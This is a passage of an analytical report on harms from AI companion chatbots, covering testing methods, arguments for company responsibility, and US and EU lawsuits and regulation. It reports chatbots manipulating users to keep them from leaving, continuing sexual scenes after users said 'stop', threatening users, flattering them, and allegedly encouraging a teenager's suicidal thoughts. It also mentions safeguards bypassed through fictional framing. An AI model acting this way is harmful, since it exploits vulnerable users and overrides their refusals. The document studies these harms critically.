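A test of one reply would miss the problem 99.5% of the time. The calculation also shows that a failure late in a conversation doesn't prove the safeguards weakened. To establish that, testers would have to compare the failure rate per reply near the start and end of many conversations. The therapist character's return to caution at message 68 suggests that chance played some part. Its later support for stopping was more sustained, which is harder to attribute to one unlucky reply.

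Longer tests can still miss a lot. Dohnány and colleagues note that real conversations sometimes last for days and that people with psychosis or mania may write in ways that are rare in training and testing. They conclude that testing can never cover every conversation and that nobody can guarantee how a chatbot will behave. But a company can find the common failures before customers encounter them.

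### Other explanations

Replies are partly random, so any product will produce some bad ones, but chance can't explain the differences between apps in the goodbye test. With 200 farewells per app, random variation would move a rate of 59% by about 7 percentage points in either direction, and Flourish's rate was zero. The products themselves must differ, possibly in the model, the instructions, the characters or the purpose of the app. Flourish differs from the others in several of these ways at once.

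Sometimes the user asks for the harmful behaviour. The simulated users asked for approval of dangerous plans, and some of the Replika users who posted screenshots had provoked the chatbot for fun. The request is then part of the cause, and the design determines whether the chatbot goes along with it. Requests can't explain the chatbots' attempts to keep users from leaving, because the simulated users in those conversations had only said they were leaving.

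Characters written by other users are a more serious complication. De Freitas and colleagues randomly chose popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and a character written to be possessive will naturally object when someone leaves. This may explain some of the high rates of manipulative replies on PolyBuzz and Talkie, but not the rate on Replika, which has no such catalogue and still produced manipulative replies to 31% of farewells. The persona-based test used two neutral characters on Character.AI and still found a higher rate of harmful replies there than on Replika. Operators also influence which characters people find. Linky, for example, had a category for "yandere" characters, an anime term for obsessive and sometimes violent lovers.

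People who come to harm may already have been vulnerable, and this explanation is the hardest to rule out. Iyer describes a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users in which those who mainly wanted companionship reported lower well-being. But people with little social support were also more likely to use the chatbot for companionship, so loneliness may have led to the use rather than resulted from it.

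*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) tries to address this problem by matching similar Reddit users and comparing how their language changed over time. It found more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, but also more expression of grief and more attention to relationships, which the researchers describe as mixed results. Matching can only account for differences that appear in the data. For example, a bereavement that someone never mentioned online could lead them both to try a companion and to write about feeling alone.

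Vulnerability and design can also combine to cause harm. A chatbot's clinging reply to a goodbye may merely irritate most people but keep a very lonely person up all night. Removing either the loneliness or the reply would have prevented all of that harm, so it makes no sense to assign 60% of it to the user and 40% to the company. Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue in *Cruel companionship* that products designed to maximise engagement can exploit loneliness in this way, though their argument is theoretical.

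### Experiments that could separate the causes

Researchers could measure random error by running the same conversation hundreds of times on one app. They could isolate the effect of a design choice by changing one feature, such as an instruction in the persona or the contents of the memory, while keeping the model and the user's messages the same. Repeating the test with different characters would show how much the characters' creators contribute to the harm. Outsiders can do only some of this, because operators don't usually let them change the system prompt or choose the model.

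Tests with simulated users can't show whether a feature harms people over time. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign willing adults to a standard companion, a companion without the feature, or no companion, and follow them for months. Measuring their loneliness at the start would show whether vulnerable people react differently. It would be wrong to give people in crisis a chatbot that researchers expect to hurt them, but a company could offer a safer version to half of its existing users and compare the results.

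Fang, a researcher interviewed for AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*, said future studies could include a group that uses no AI and recruit people who are already severely lonely or depressed. In *AI Chatbots as Companions*, a report for the US Congress, Greene-Sanders (2026) suggests that lawmakers consider funding long-term studies. If companies have tested different goodbye messages or notifications on their users, their records may already contain some of the answers.

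### Do newer models do better?

Some of the harms probably lessen as models improve, but the tests described here can't show whether they do, because none compared an older and a newer model in the same companion app. The history of ChatGPT suggests that progress is uneven. The April 2025 update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, while some people who had a companion on ChatGPT found that its successor, GPT-5, flattered them less.

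A safer model helps only if the operator uses it. Character.AI has changed its models to save money, so test results from 2025 may no longer describe its service, which could now be safer or less safe. An operator can also make a cautious model less cautious by instructing it to play a devoted, always supportive persona.

*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* proposes using the harmful replies it found as negative examples in fine-tuning, so that a model learns to prefer replies that redirect the user or set a limit. A company that did this would need to test the model on new conversations, because a model can learn to avoid the failures it was trained on and still make others.

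## Why should the company, and not the user, be responsible?

A company's design can contribute to a harm without the company being to blame for it. A user who provokes a chatbot contributes too, and so may a stranger who wrote the chatbot's character. Anyone who holds the company responsible therefore needs a further reason. Researchers and philosophers offer four: the company has the most control, it can foresee the harm, it profits from users' attachment, and it invites their trust. These are moral arguments, and a company can have a moral duty that no court would enforce.

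### Control and foresight

Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026), in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, combine control and foresight in one argument:

1. People have a duty to take reasonable steps against harm that they can foresee and are able to prevent.
2. A chatbot company can foresee general kinds of harm, because it can monitor conversations and knows how it designed the product.
3. The company can reduce those harms, because it can change the chatbot after release.
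4. If it fails to take reasonable steps, it is therefore morally responsible for the harm that results, even if it intended none.

The paper's title refers to Goethe's 1774 novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, which people linked to suicides among young men who identified with its hero. Voinea and colleagues treat talking to a chatbot as taking part in fiction. They draw on the philosopher Kendall Walton, who compared reading a novel to a child's game of make-believe, in which a cup can serve as a stethoscope. People can be moved by a character they know is not real, so a user hurt by a chatbot is not necessarily deluded. The researchers then compare chatbots with two older kinds of fiction.

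| | Novel | Video game | Companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides the content | The author | The developer, with some choices by players | The user and the chatbot together, within the company's limits |
| What the creator can change after release | Nothing, short of a new edition | Rules and content, through updates | The chatbot's personality, limits and warnings, at any time |
| What the creator can observe | Very little | Patterns in players' behaviour | Individual conversations and patterns across them |
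| When the experience ends | At the end of a chapter or the book | Usually after a level or mission | At no natural point |

Voinea and colleagues argue that a chatbot company bears more responsibility than a novelist does, even though it decides less of the content. Goethe could not rewrite copies of his novel after they were sold or see how readers were reacting to them, but a company can change its chatbot after release and see how users are reacting.

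They add that companies make the fiction "leaky" by weakening the barriers between it and real life. A companion remembers past conversations, says it missed the user, and appears in what looks like an ordinary messaging app. If some users then lose track of what is real, the company has helped cause the confusion and could have expected it, especially among children and teenagers.

Replika's history supports the premise about control. Namvarpour and colleagues found that complaints of sexual harassment surged around September 2022, when the company let Replika's avatars send selfies, and fell significantly after it restricted sexual content in early 2023. Other things may have changed at the same time, but the pattern suggests that the company's decisions affected how often users had reason to complain. Voinea and colleagues cite the 2023 restriction as an example of a company acting once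 it noticed a harm. The restriction is better evidence that the company could act than that it acted promptly, because reviewers had been reporting the problem in public for more than five years and Italy's regulator had just intervened.

### Unpredictable models

A company can't predict each of its chatbot's replies, but it can predict roughly how often something will go wrong, and that is enough foresight to create a duty. Suppose a chatbot writes 10 million replies a day and one in 100,000 ignores a user's refusal. The company should expect about 100 failures a day, and if the failures are independent, the number will be between 80 and 120 on about 95% of days. Developers often argue that they should not have to answer for behaviour they did not intend, because nobody can fully trace or explain a model's output, but a company can estimate its failure rate without doing either.

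Voinea and colleagues accept that some harms are impossible to foresee and that monitoring software misreads sarcasm and idioms. They therefore ask companies for reasonable steps rather than perfect safety. But if a chatbot keeps causing grave harm despite serious efforts to fix it, they think the company may have to withdraw it.

Monitoring intrudes on users' privacy because it involves examining intimate conversations. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that a company has a duty to look for patterns of harm that users can't see for themselves, such as a delusion that grows over months. Lange also recognises that this gives the company more power over its users. On this view, a company may choose a system that prevents it from seeing chats in order to protect privacy, but not in order to avoid finding out about harm.

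### Profit

The argument from profit has a simple form:

1. Whoever profits from exposing other people to a risk should pay to reduce it.
2. Companion companies profit from users' attachment, which exposes users to risks such as dependence and grief.
3. Companion companies should therefore pay to reduce those risks.

But users also benefit from the attachment, and companies do not always make money from it, as Character.AI's losses in 2026 show. Making a profit is also not a fault in itself. The argument is therefore more useful for deciding who should pay for safeguards than who is to blame.

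Lange makes a stronger case by treating profit as a conflict of interest. The company decides how the chatbot should treat users, but it also has an interest in keeping them in the app. Lange compares the company to a trustee who invests a client's money in a venture she profits from. The trustee does wrong even if the investment succeeds, because the client can't rely on her judgement. A company that is losing money can have the same conflict, perhaps more acutely.

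Lange argues that companies can still pursue profit but should remove the conflict of interest where they can. Otherwise, they should protect decisions about users from it, for example by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the chatbot's behaviour. If neither is possible, Lange concludes that they must stop the conflicted activity, which would be a drastic demand on a business that sells companionship subscriptions.

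### Invited trust

The fourth argument starts from what companies lead users to expect:

1. Anyone who invites people to rely on them for something important, which those people can't check for themselves, owes them care and honesty.
2. Companion companies invite this reliance through their marketing and design.
3. Users can't inspect a chatbot's training, its hidden instructions or the company's plans for it.
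4. Companion companies therefore owe their users care and honesty.

Luka marketed Replika as "a companion who cares", and app stores listed it under "Health and Fitness". A sceptic could object that a slogan doesn't commit a company to anything, and that companies also publish disclaimers, such as Character.AI's notice to users that everything its characters say is made up.

Lange replies that the invitation to trust comes mainly from the product. A chatbot that expresses constant concern for a user invites trust in every conversation, and a sentence in the terms of service does not cancel that invitation. Lange therefore thinks that the company has duties like those of a *fiduciary*, someone such as a trustee who must act in another person's interests. This argument is persuasive for an app sold as a caring friend. It is less persuasive for a general assistant that a user has turned into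 a partner, though Lange believes that months of personal use can create the same duties. Legal scholars have objected to similar proposals for online platforms, partly because the conflict of interest is built into the business.

### Adults who accept the risks

Adults are free to read disturbing novels and take up dangerous sports, so it seems patronising to stop them from choosing dark or erotic role-play. Many committed users share this view. The 20 people interviewed for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* generally wanted neither a ban nor a complete lack of rules. One supported intervention when a user talks about suicide, but not safeguards that "basically neuter the personality of the AI". Another felt punished when ChatGPT changed its tone after they expressed a feeling. The researchers recruited these people from companion forums, so users who left after a bad experience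 might disagree.

A company that respects adults' choices still has some duties to them, because people consent only to particular things. Someone who asks for romance has not agreed to a chatbot that ignores the word "stop". Users also can't knowingly accept a risk that comes from an instruction they have never seen or an update the company has not announced.

Autonomy is therefore a good reason to give users controls that work. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) recommends laws that target design features rather than content and let users choose their own options. A company could follow this recommendation by making its stop command reliable while still offering romance to adults who want it.

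### When several parties share the blame

Some companies have responded to complaints by blaming the user. One interviewee in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* recalled a lead developer telling people on a forum that they must have said something the chatbot picked up on. A Replika moderator suggested to another interviewee that they had probably tried to get around the safeguards. Some users do provoke their chatbots, but a company that keeps chat records can check them before accusing a user.

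Other users can also influence a chatbot if the company trains its model on their conversations. One reviewer suspected that people had turned Replika into "a big pervert" this way. But the company chooses which conversations to use, and developers have known about the danger since 2016, when users manipulated Microsoft's chatbot Tay into producing offensive messages.

When several parties shape a chatbot, Lange's rule assigns duties according to each party's control over it. The table applies this rule to the parties involved in a typical app.

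| Party | What it controls | What it can reasonably do |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's training, and access to it if the developer hosts it | Test the model and warn operators about known faults |
| Operator | Instructions, filters, memory, settings and monitoring | Make refusals and settings work, and act on complaints |
| Character creator | The persona's text | Describe the character honestly |
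| App store | The app's listing and age rating | Correct a misleading rating and investigate repeated complaints |
| User | Their own messages and choice of settings | Avoid deliberately defeating safeguards |

One party's responsibility for a harm does not reduce another's. If a creator publishes a cruel character under a friendly description and the operator ignores 50 reports about it, both are at fault. The operator is usually the most responsible because it can intervene at every stage.

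### Is this a moral panic?

Freethink's *A tragedy, a lawsuit, and the birth of an AI moral panic* discusses Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after forming a romantic attachment to a Character.AI chatbot. The article compares his mother's lawsuit with earlier ones, including a 1985 suit over an Ozzy Osbourne song and a 2021 suit over a Netflix series. Those suits generally failed, partly because the families could not show that the song or show caused the death. The article argues that the chatbot tried to talk Setzer out of suicide when he raised it, and that its later pleas for him to "come home" may have been part of the fantasy.

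Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* adds that even psychiatrists have lost patients who gave no sign of planning suicide. Outsiders should therefore be careful about naming the cause of any one death.

This is a good objection to confident claims that a chatbot killed someone, but a weaker one to the company's duty of care, because a songwriter does not receive messages from suicidal listeners. Freethink concedes that the chatbot failed to alert anyone and that a lawyer could argue this was negligent. It also warns that many users are only acting out a crisis, so reporting every dramatic scene would waste emergency workers' time. Showing the user a helpline number would avoid that problem.

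Many other complaints do not depend on disputed claims about what caused a harm. When a chatbot continues a sexual scene after a user refuses, the wrong is visible in the chat record. Freethink calls for rigorous research before lawmakers act, which makes sense for restrictions that would heavily burden users. A company needs much less evidence to justify a reliable stop command, which would hardly burden them.

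### What restrictions could take away

Some safeguards remove things that people value, and users have been distressed when companies restricted their companions. In one study in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. But if companionship harmed users in the long run, a company would have a stronger reason to limit it.

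Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined this link in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, a survey of 1,131 adult Character.AI users in the United States. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. All had used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three characters. The researchers averaged their answers to six questions, on topics such as life satisfaction, mood and loneliness, into a well-being score. A smaller group of 237 also donated 4,664 chat sessions.

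The researchers measured companionship in three ways. A negative coefficient in the table means that companionship use was associated with lower well-being among people similar in age, gender, relationship status, length of use and overall intensity of use.

| Measure of companionship use | How common it was | Coefficient for well-being |
|---|---|---|
| User chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots | 11.8% of users | −0.48 |
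| User described their chatbot as a friend, partner or similar | 51.0% of users | −0.32 |
| Share of the user's donated chats that involved companionship | 92.9% of donors had at least one such chat | −0.27 |

More intense use of chatbots in general was associated with higher well-being in the full survey (0.27), but not among the people who donated chats. Wanting chatbots mainly for companionship was more strongly linked to low well-being among people who used them intensively or were more willing to share personal information, but only with the first measure of companionship. The researchers also found no sign that a chatbot's companionship made up for having few close friends and relatives.

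None of this shows that companionship use lowers well-being, because the survey measured both at the same time. People who are already unhappy may be more likely to seek a companion. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 users are already unhappy, and that 20% of them want companionship, compared with 8% of the other 700. The companionship group then has 60 unhappy people and 56 others, so 52% of it is unhappy, compared with 27% of the remaining users. Companionship users look much worse off in this example even though the chatbot has had no effect on them.

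The survey also can't rule out a third factor that explains both. The researchers adjusted for several differences between people, but the factors in their main model explained only about 14% of the variation in well-being. They also surveyed only current users, so they missed people who had quit because the chatbot upset them or because they no longer needed it. The same limits apply to the positive result for intense use, so companies can't cite it as proof that more chatting is good for people.

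According to Stanford University (2026), the researchers suspect several causes, including chatbots' inability to share personal information as a human would. The survey did not test these explanations. But the donated chats do strengthen the argument that companies can foresee harm. Suicidal thoughts came up in 18% of the conversations in which users revealed a lot about themselves, so a company that invites such intimacy should expect to encounter them.

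The weak evidence about what causes these harms matters most for broad restrictions. Voinea and colleagues suggest that companies limit memory and personalisation and remove human-like traits such as first-person language. Those changes could take away much of what users enjoy. Lange argues that a company wrongs its users if it redesigns their companion to suit its own idea of what is good for them, even if that idea is correct, but makes exceptions for legal requirements, preventing abuse, and protecting minors and third parties. Until there is better evidence of long-term harm, it seems best to let adults decide about features like memory and to require safeguards against specific, documented harms.

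### One refusal, three cases

Suppose an adult sets a companion to "friend", but it makes a sexual advance and continues after the user writes "stop". Many Replika reviewers described something very similar.

All four arguments support holding the company responsible. It designed the setting and could check replies against it. Once earlier users had complained, it could foresee the failure. It would also profit if the advance led to an offer of a paid upgrade, and it had invited the user to rely on the "friend" setting by providing it. The objections are weak here. The user chose the opposite of a sexual role-play, and people who want one would lose nothing if the setting worked. There may also be few others to blame. According to Namvarpour and colleagues, Replika's chief executive said in 2021 that the app ran on the company's own fine-tuned version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model. The user is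 not responsible for the advance just because they could have deleted the app.

The company would be less at fault if this were the first such failure, it had tested the setting properly, and it fixed the problem quickly.

If an informed adult asks for an erotic role-play, the user is responsible for that choice, and the company does nothing wrong merely by providing the scene. If the user then says "stop" and the chatbot continues, responsibility for what follows shifts back to the company. However, a character in a story may say "stop" without the user wanting the scene to end. The company can solve this by offering a separate command that always ends the scene. If the user knows about that command and doesn't use it, the company has a much better excuse for letting the scene continue.

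In the third case, the user again chooses "friend" and says "stop", but the operator is a small company using someone else's model. Chai was in this position in 2023, when it had a handful of employees, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Its chatbots used GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. After a Belgian man who had been talking to one of these chatbots died by suicide, a Chai co-founder said it would be inaccurate to blame EleutherAI's model. In another report there, he said that "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's work.

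An operator that retrains a model in this way takes on most of the responsibility for the result. The developer of a model that anyone can download can't monitor or change the copies, much like a novelist after publication. It should still test the model before release and disclose known faults, though Lange leaves open what duties such developers have. A developer that hosts its model itself keeps more control. If it changes the model without warning and the operator's "friend" setting stops working, much of the blame shifts to the developer until the operator learns of the problem and has had time to respond.

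A small operator can reasonably do only so much monitoring, but its size does not excuse the lack of a working stop command. Even without access to the model's parameters, the operator can write a simple rule that ends the scene when a user enters the command. If it can't make that work, it should not offer sexual role-play.

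## Can a company be held liable when its chatbot harms a user?

To win a lawsuit against a chatbot company, a user must show that the harm fits a claim the law recognises and prove each part of that claim. American judges have let some claims proceed, but the best-known case ended in a settlement and many others are still pending. The law is therefore unsettled, especially for people whose injuries are purely psychological.

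### Three kinds of claim

One Replika reviewer reported many panic attacks and sleepless nights after the chatbot said it would chase them. Suppose the reviewer lives in the United States, has no physical injury, and sues Luka, the company that makes Replika. Injury claims mostly fall under state law, so the outcome would depend partly on where the reviewer lives.

*Negligence* is a failure to take reasonable care. The user would have to prove that Luka owed them a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable company would have been, that this caused the harm, and that the law allows damages for that kind of harm. Earlier complaints could help show that Luka should have expected threatening messages. The last requirement is the main obstacle, because many states limit claims for emotional harm alone. Florida's "impact rule" generally bars damages for negligently caused distress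 unless there was also a physical impact or injury. California allows such claims more readily when the company owed a duty directly to the claimant, but the distress must be serious. A panic attack has physical symptoms, such as a racing heart, which might be enough in some states, though a medical record would be much better evidence of them than an app review.

*Strict product liability* does not require proof of carelessness. The claimant has to show that the company sold a product, that the product was defective, and that the defect caused an injury. The defect may be an unsafe design or a missing warning. Some courts ask whether a design was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and others ask whether its risks outweighed its benefits. The user could argue that nobody expects a caring companion to threaten them. But many states have adopted a version of the rule from the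 Restatement, an influential summary of American law, and that version covers "physical harm" to people or property. Panic attacks may not qualify, even if the chatbot was plainly defective.

*Consumer-protection* laws prohibit misleading or unfair business practices. A private claimant usually has to show that such a practice caused them a loss. The user could point to Luka's slogan, "a companion who cares", but would find it easier to recover the price of a subscription than compensation for panic. Florida's statute excludes claims for personal injury, and California's unfair competition law requires a private claimant to have lost money or property. Someone who used the free version might therefore have no claim under either law.

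### The ruling in Garcia

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company that runs Character.AI, in October 2024, after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She also sued its two founders and Google. The defendants asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the judge dismissed one of the main claims and allowed the others to proceed.

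At that stage, a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal wrong. The court therefore did not find that the app was defective or that it caused Setzer's death.

| Claim | Defendants' main objection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | The app is a service, not a product | Could proceed for defects in the app, but not for the ideas it expressed |
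| Negligence | The company had no special relationship with Setzer, so it owed him no duty | Could proceed, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the company could control |
| Negligence based on a Florida law against simulated sex online with a child under 16 | The complaint described no simulated sexual activity | Could proceed, because neither side had argued the point in detail |
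| Failure to warn | Nothing showed that Garcia paid attention to warnings | Could proceed, because she said she would have kept her son off the app |
| Deceptive and unfair practices | Nothing showed that deception had harmed Setzer | Could proceed, because characters allegedly insisted they were real and Setzer allegedly believed them |
| Unjust enrichment | Setzer got premium features in return for his money | Could proceed, because his personal data may have been worth more than he received |
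| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | The conduct was not outrageous and was not aimed at Garcia | Failed on both grounds |

The claim that failed seems best suited to a user whom a chatbot has harassed, because it exists to compensate for emotional harm. But the court noted that in Florida the claim typically requires offensive physical contact, and that obscene comments and verbal invitations to have sex are not enough. Because a chatbot that only sends messages can't touch anyone, the Replika user with panic attacks would probably lose this claim in Florida too, as would many of the people who reported sexual advances.

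The ruling on deceptive practices may also be less helpful to other users than it looks, because a defendant in a later case could raise the Florida statute's exclusion of personal injury claims, which the judge did not discuss.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products. In earlier cases, they rejected product liability claims over the content of video games and Dungeons & Dragons books. Garcia objected to what the characters wrote about sex and suicide, but also to how the app worked. She alleged that it did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms.

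The judge allowed the product claims as far as they concerned such features, reasoning that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects. She cited a case in which a person hit by a Lyft driver blamed the Lyft app for distracting the driver. A Florida court had treated that app as a product because the claim was about how it worked, not any idea it expressed.

If other courts follow this approach, it will matter a great deal whether a user complains about the chatbot's words ("Replika threatened me") or about a feature ("the stop command didn't work"). Many of the Replika reviewers who reported failed settings could frame their experience as a complaint about a feature.

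In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman rejects the distinction between an app's design and its expression. He argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app expresses, and that design choices are themselves a form of expression. This argument is persuasive for human mannerisms, since a character's nervous stutter consists of words. It is less persuasive for a stop command, because a court can check whether the command ends a scene without judging the scene's content.

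Goldman also argued that an app can't be defective for lacking age checks, because the First Amendment's protection of free speech prevents the government from requiring them. That objection became weaker in June 2025, about a month after the Garcia ruling, when the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on websites with a large amount of sexual material harmful to minors. The decision doesn't settle whether a state can require age checks for every chatbot.

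### Is a chatbot's reply protected speech?

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment barred the whole case, because users have a right to receive what the chatbot writes. The judge agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output of Character.AI's model was speech "at this stage".

She reasoned that speech expresses something, and that it was unclear whether any person had chosen to express what the model produced. She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked whether a company that lets an AI system make decisions about content is still making its own expressive choice.

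Critics think the judge was plainly wrong. Goldman argues that words strung together are speech by definition and that the only real question is who the speaker is. The free-speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls her analysis cursory and argues that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. Their objection has some force, because people value a chatbot's stories for much the same reasons they value a novel. But the judge left open whether a chatbot's replies are protected, and she could have reached a different view after hearing evidence.

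### Google's part in the case

The court also let Garcia pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component. Character.AI's founders had worked on language models at Google, and Garcia alleged that Google supplied Character.AI with intellectual property, AI technology and the specialised computing it needed. She also alleged that Google knew from its own employees' research that such models could mislead people. The judge thought these allegations could support a claim that Google had helped Character.AI distribute a defective product.

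In this ruling, the judge relied on Google's alleged close involvement in the product. She said it would not be enough for liability if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. A developer that only publishes a model for anyone to download therefore has a better defence than one that helps an operator build its app. Goldman fears that the ruling could make any developer that lets other companies build on its model strictly liable for their products, but the ruling is narrower than that.

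### The settlement

Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court then dismissed the lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) notes that the court documents did not disclose the terms.

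Garcia's case settled, so the court dismissed it before a jury could consider what caused her son's death. The settlement is not a finding that the companies did anything wrong. Other courts don't have to follow the 2025 ruling, though lawyers can cite it.

### Raine and the cases against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide that April. MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety* lists wrongful death and violation of California's unfair competition law among their main claims against OpenAI. They also argue, under both strict liability and negligence, that ChatGPT's design was defective and its warnings were inadequate.

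The Raines allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling his family about them. They say that OpenAI's monitoring software repeatedly flagged his messages but that the company did nothing. They also allege that OpenAI weakened its safeguards before releasing GPT-4o, the model he used.

OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that Adam Raine had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot directed him more than 100 times to crisis resources and people he trusted. It also says that he broke the company's terms of use and got around the chatbot's warnings by pretending to write about a fictional character.

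If the Raines can prove that the company's software flagged their son's messages, their negligence claim will be much stronger. They would no longer have to rely on the general point that some users will be suicidal, because OpenAI would have had warnings about this particular user. OpenAI can present the 100 referrals as evidence of reasonable care, but the Raines can ask why the company let the conversations continue after so many warnings.

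A strict liability claim depends less on how careful OpenAI was than on how safe ChatGPT was. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the Raines argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. OpenAI's argument about misuse may also be weaker under this claim, because product makers generally have to allow for foreseeable misuse. Many people ask chatbots for fiction, so a company should expect some users in crisis to present their questions as part of a story.

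In February 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate *Raine* with 11 other cases against OpenAI. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that the judge put the cases on hold until the court system assigned a trial judge. Coordination saves the parties from arguing the same legal points in several courts, but each claimant still has to prove what happened to them or their relative.

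MLex appears to be mistaken in describing all 12 cases as wrongful death cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the motion for coordination, which discusses eight cases, only five of them with wrongful death claims. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that some claimants allege psychological harm to themselves, for example from ChatGPT reinforcing their delusions.

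A later lawsuit most resembles the example of panic attacks. Tech Observer reports that Paul Hebert, founder of the AI Recovery Collective, sued OpenAI in May 2026 over psychological harm that he says ChatGPT caused over several months. He alleges that the company did not respond to four notifications about suicide. His claims include product liability and emotional distress, so a ruling on them could show whether a living user can recover damages in California for psychological harm from a chatbot.

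### Eight states against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. Florida filed a similar case in June, so courts in nine states may consider many of the same claims and could reach different answers.

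The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were not. They say ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and promoted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. On companionship, they argue that ChatGPT's excessive agreement and imitation of human emotion were ways to manipulate users and make them dependent.

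These are all allegations. OpenAI responded that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company had introduced in August a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with parental controls.

Unlike the Replika user with panic attacks, attorneys general can generally seek penalties for misleading claims without proving that a particular person was injured. They still have to show that the claims were misleading, and courts often treat vague praise such as "trustworthy" as ordinary sales talk. The states may do better with the checkable statements in their complaints, such as OpenAI's age ratings for the app and its pledge to devote more computing power to safety research.

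The eight states suing OpenAI are asking for financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Penalties usually go to the state, so individual users would benefit mainly from the safeguards. The cases could also end in a settlement. Meta had recently agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims about children's safety, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026).

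### When the company is bankrupt

A user with a strong claim will recover little if the company can't pay. When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, the filing triggered an *automatic stay*, which halts most lawsuits against a bankrupt company. An injured user must instead submit a claim to the bankruptcy court by a deadline. If the parties can't agree on a claim for injury or death, the claimant can have a trial in an ordinary federal court.

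A user who wins a claim against a bankrupt company may receive only part of the award. Injured people are usually unsecured creditors, who are paid after lenders with collateral and after the costs of the bankruptcy. If $5 million is left for unsecured creditors who are owed $50 million, each would receive 10 cents on the dollar, so a user with a $200,000 award would get $20,000. Insurance may cover more of the award. If Character.AI still owed families money under the January settlements when it filed, those debts would normally become claims in the bankruptcy.

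The bankruptcy stay does not normally protect other defendants, such as Google or the company's founders. A state can also continue a lawsuit to enforce its consumer-protection laws, as Kentucky could in the case it filed in January 2026, but it can't collect money from the company outside the bankruptcy. A buyer usually takes a bankrupt company's assets free of earlier claims, so a new owner of Character.AI would be responsible for what it does with the chatbots but not, in most cases, for harm that occurred before the sale.

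### Regulators in the United States and Italy

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive and unfair practices. In January 2025, the advocacy groups Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project asked it to investigate Replika. They alleged that its maker, Luka, had marketed the app deceptively and designed it to make vulnerable people emotionally dependent. The FTC does not have to act on such complaints, and users can't sue under the federal law it enforces.

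In September 2025, the FTC opened a broader inquiry into companion chatbots. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from engagement, approve characters, test for harm and protect children. Luka did not receive an order. The FTC used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Such a study can't itself lead to a fine or compensation, though the FTC may use what it learns in later cases.

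Italy's data protection authority has gone further, fining Luka €5 million in April 2025. It found that Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for using people's data by early February 2023, when the regulator issued its emergency order. It also found that Luka's privacy notice was inadequate and that Replika had no real age checks, although the company said it excluded minors. The checks Luka added later still had flaws.

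These findings are about data and age checks. The regulator found that the company had failed to keep children out, which some of the Replika reviewers had also complained about. It did not decide whether Replika had sexually harassed anyone, and the fine did not compensate users.

### The argument from EU law

Namvarpour and colleagues, the Drexel University researchers who studied the Replika reviews, argue that Luka could be liable under European law. They rely mainly on the revised Product Liability Directive and the proposed AI Liability Directive, and their argument based on the first is much stronger.

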